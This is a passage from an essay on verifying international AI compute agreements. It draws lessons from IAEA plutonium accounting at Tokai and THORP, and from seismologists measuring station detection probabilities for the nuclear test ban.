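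A fuel plant at Tokai in Japan illustrates the measurement problem. Soon after it opened in 1988, plutonium began sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could estimate how much was stuck without opening the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%. For 69 kg, that is roughly 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. Even if all the unaccounted-for plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA couldn't rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

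The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Replacing the gloveboxes and recovering the plutonium cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kg was still unexplained, but the figure had not fallen below 8 kg. Getting this far had taken more than two years, against a target of one month.

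There was no sign that anyone had taken anything from Tokai, but a leak at the British reprocessing plant THORP provided an accidental test with a real loss. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, escaped from a broken pipe into another part of the building. The plant's accounting staff were the first to notice a discrepancy, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The European inspectors responsible for the plant worked to the same one-month standard as the IAEA, but they hadn't raised an alarm.

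### What a missed target is good for

The best defence of these targets is that missing one still shows where inspection is weak. At Tokai, comparing the 15% error with 8 kg showed that the IAEA couldn't do its job and gave the agency a reason to insist on opening the gloveboxes. Without that comparison, the error might have passed as normal for a difficult measurement. The published targets also let both Cochran and Kuperman's group calculate how far the inspections fell short.

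However, setting a target does not ensure that it is met. The operator at Tokai relented because of bad publicity, not because the IAEA had missed a goal. An agency that must report its results every year also has a motive to choose goals it can reach, and the relaxed accounting standard appears to be an example. The original figure at least stayed public, so anyone can compare 8 kg with 246 kg and see how much the IAEA relaxed the standard.

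The IAEA also admitted what it couldn't quantify. In 1983 it gave its target for nuclear material accounting but said it had no satisfactory way to work out how much cameras and seals added, so it couldn't calculate an overall detection probability for most plants. AI researchers could do the same, for example by giving a figure for random chip inspections and stating that nobody has one for network taps.

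A figure that covers only part of the problem can create false confidence. The IAEA's targets applied to declared plants, and its inspections weren't designed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered in 1991.

The IAEA set goals that its instruments couldn't reach at some plants, and it kept using those goals for decades. This counts against citing immature measurement as a reason to leave out targets.

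### Seismologists who measured first

The scientists who prepared for the test ban concentrated on detection performance. Their international forum was the Group of Scientific Experts, whose two decades of work Daley holds up as a model for AI. In NORSAR's *P-wave Detectability Study of Existing World-Wide Seismograph Stations* (1977), Norwegian seismologists explained that nobody could accurately judge how well the world could monitor underground explosions without first knowing in detail what the existing stations could detect. The most reliable way to find out was to watch each station over a long period and count the distant events it reported.

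Earthquakes make it practical to measure a seismic station's detection probability, because they provide frequent test cases of many sizes. Suppose other stations confirmed 200 earthquakes of a certain size, and the station under test reported 180 of them. Its detection probability at that size is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. Repeating the count for other sizes gives a curve showing how detection probability rises with earthquake size.

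Measurements of single stations can also be combined. If ten stations each have a 60% chance of recording an event, and the network needs four reports to count it as detected, the network will detect the event about 94% of the time, provided that the stations miss events independently. Seismologists can test that assumption on the whole network over the next few hundred earthquakes, but the layers of an AI verification system have not been tested together in this way.

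Researchers can draw a curve like this before anyone decides which explosions matter. Governments can argue later about whether to worry about one kiloton or ten, and read off the detection probability for either. Researchers can therefore measure detection probabilities despite disagreement about the threat model or uncertainty about how much risk governments will accept.

AI researchers could use the ordinary training runs that companies carry out all the time as seismologists used earthquakes. If companies told a referee when each run took place and how large it was, a verifier could measure how often its meters detected runs of different sizes. But nobody disguises an ordinary training run, so verifiers would still have to study disguised training separately, as seismologists did with muffled explosions.

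AI measurements would also go out of date faster. The rock under a seismograph hardly changes in twenty years, but a meter tested on one generation of chips may need retesting on the next.

### What AI compute lacks

SAGSI could put a number on "significant quantities" because a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium. No one has identified a comparable threshold for computing, and a model doesn't become dangerous at some fixed number of FLOP.

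The contrast is a little less sharp because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on its yield and its builder's skill. Cochran reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that range from 1 kg for a skilled designer building a one-kiloton bomb to 6 kg for an unskilled one building a 20-kiloton bomb. The group thinks the IAEA should cut its figure from 8 kg to about 1 kg. The official figure is partly a convention, but physics keeps the range of plausible figures fairly narrow. The IAEA's figure is about eight times the group's, whereas the largest of Shavit's examples of possible training thresholds is more than 40,000 times the smallest.

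How much 8 kg matters also depends on who has it. The IAEA noted in 1983 that losing track of one significant quantity could have serious political consequences in a state without nuclear weapons, but would mean almost nothing in a state that already had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections are mainly meant to stop states from getting a first bomb. A compute agreement between the United States and China would limit two countries that already have advanced AI, so it would have no line as clear as the one between having no bomb and having one.

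The countries with nuclear arsenals also never had to accept these inspections on the same terms as other countries. They choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw them, as Carlson and colleagues explain. The IAEA's targets are therefore weak evidence of what detection probability two leading powers would accept for checks on each other.

Even if the parties to an AI agreement adopted a conventional threshold, it might not last. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium was the same in 2022 as in 1983, but at the rate of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model falls tenfold in two years. If that continued, the number would fall a thousandfold in six years, the time that passed between the nuclear model agreement and SAGSI's values. A verifier using Shavit's sampling scheme would then need roughly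 a thousand times as many inspections to keep the same detection probability for an equally capable model.
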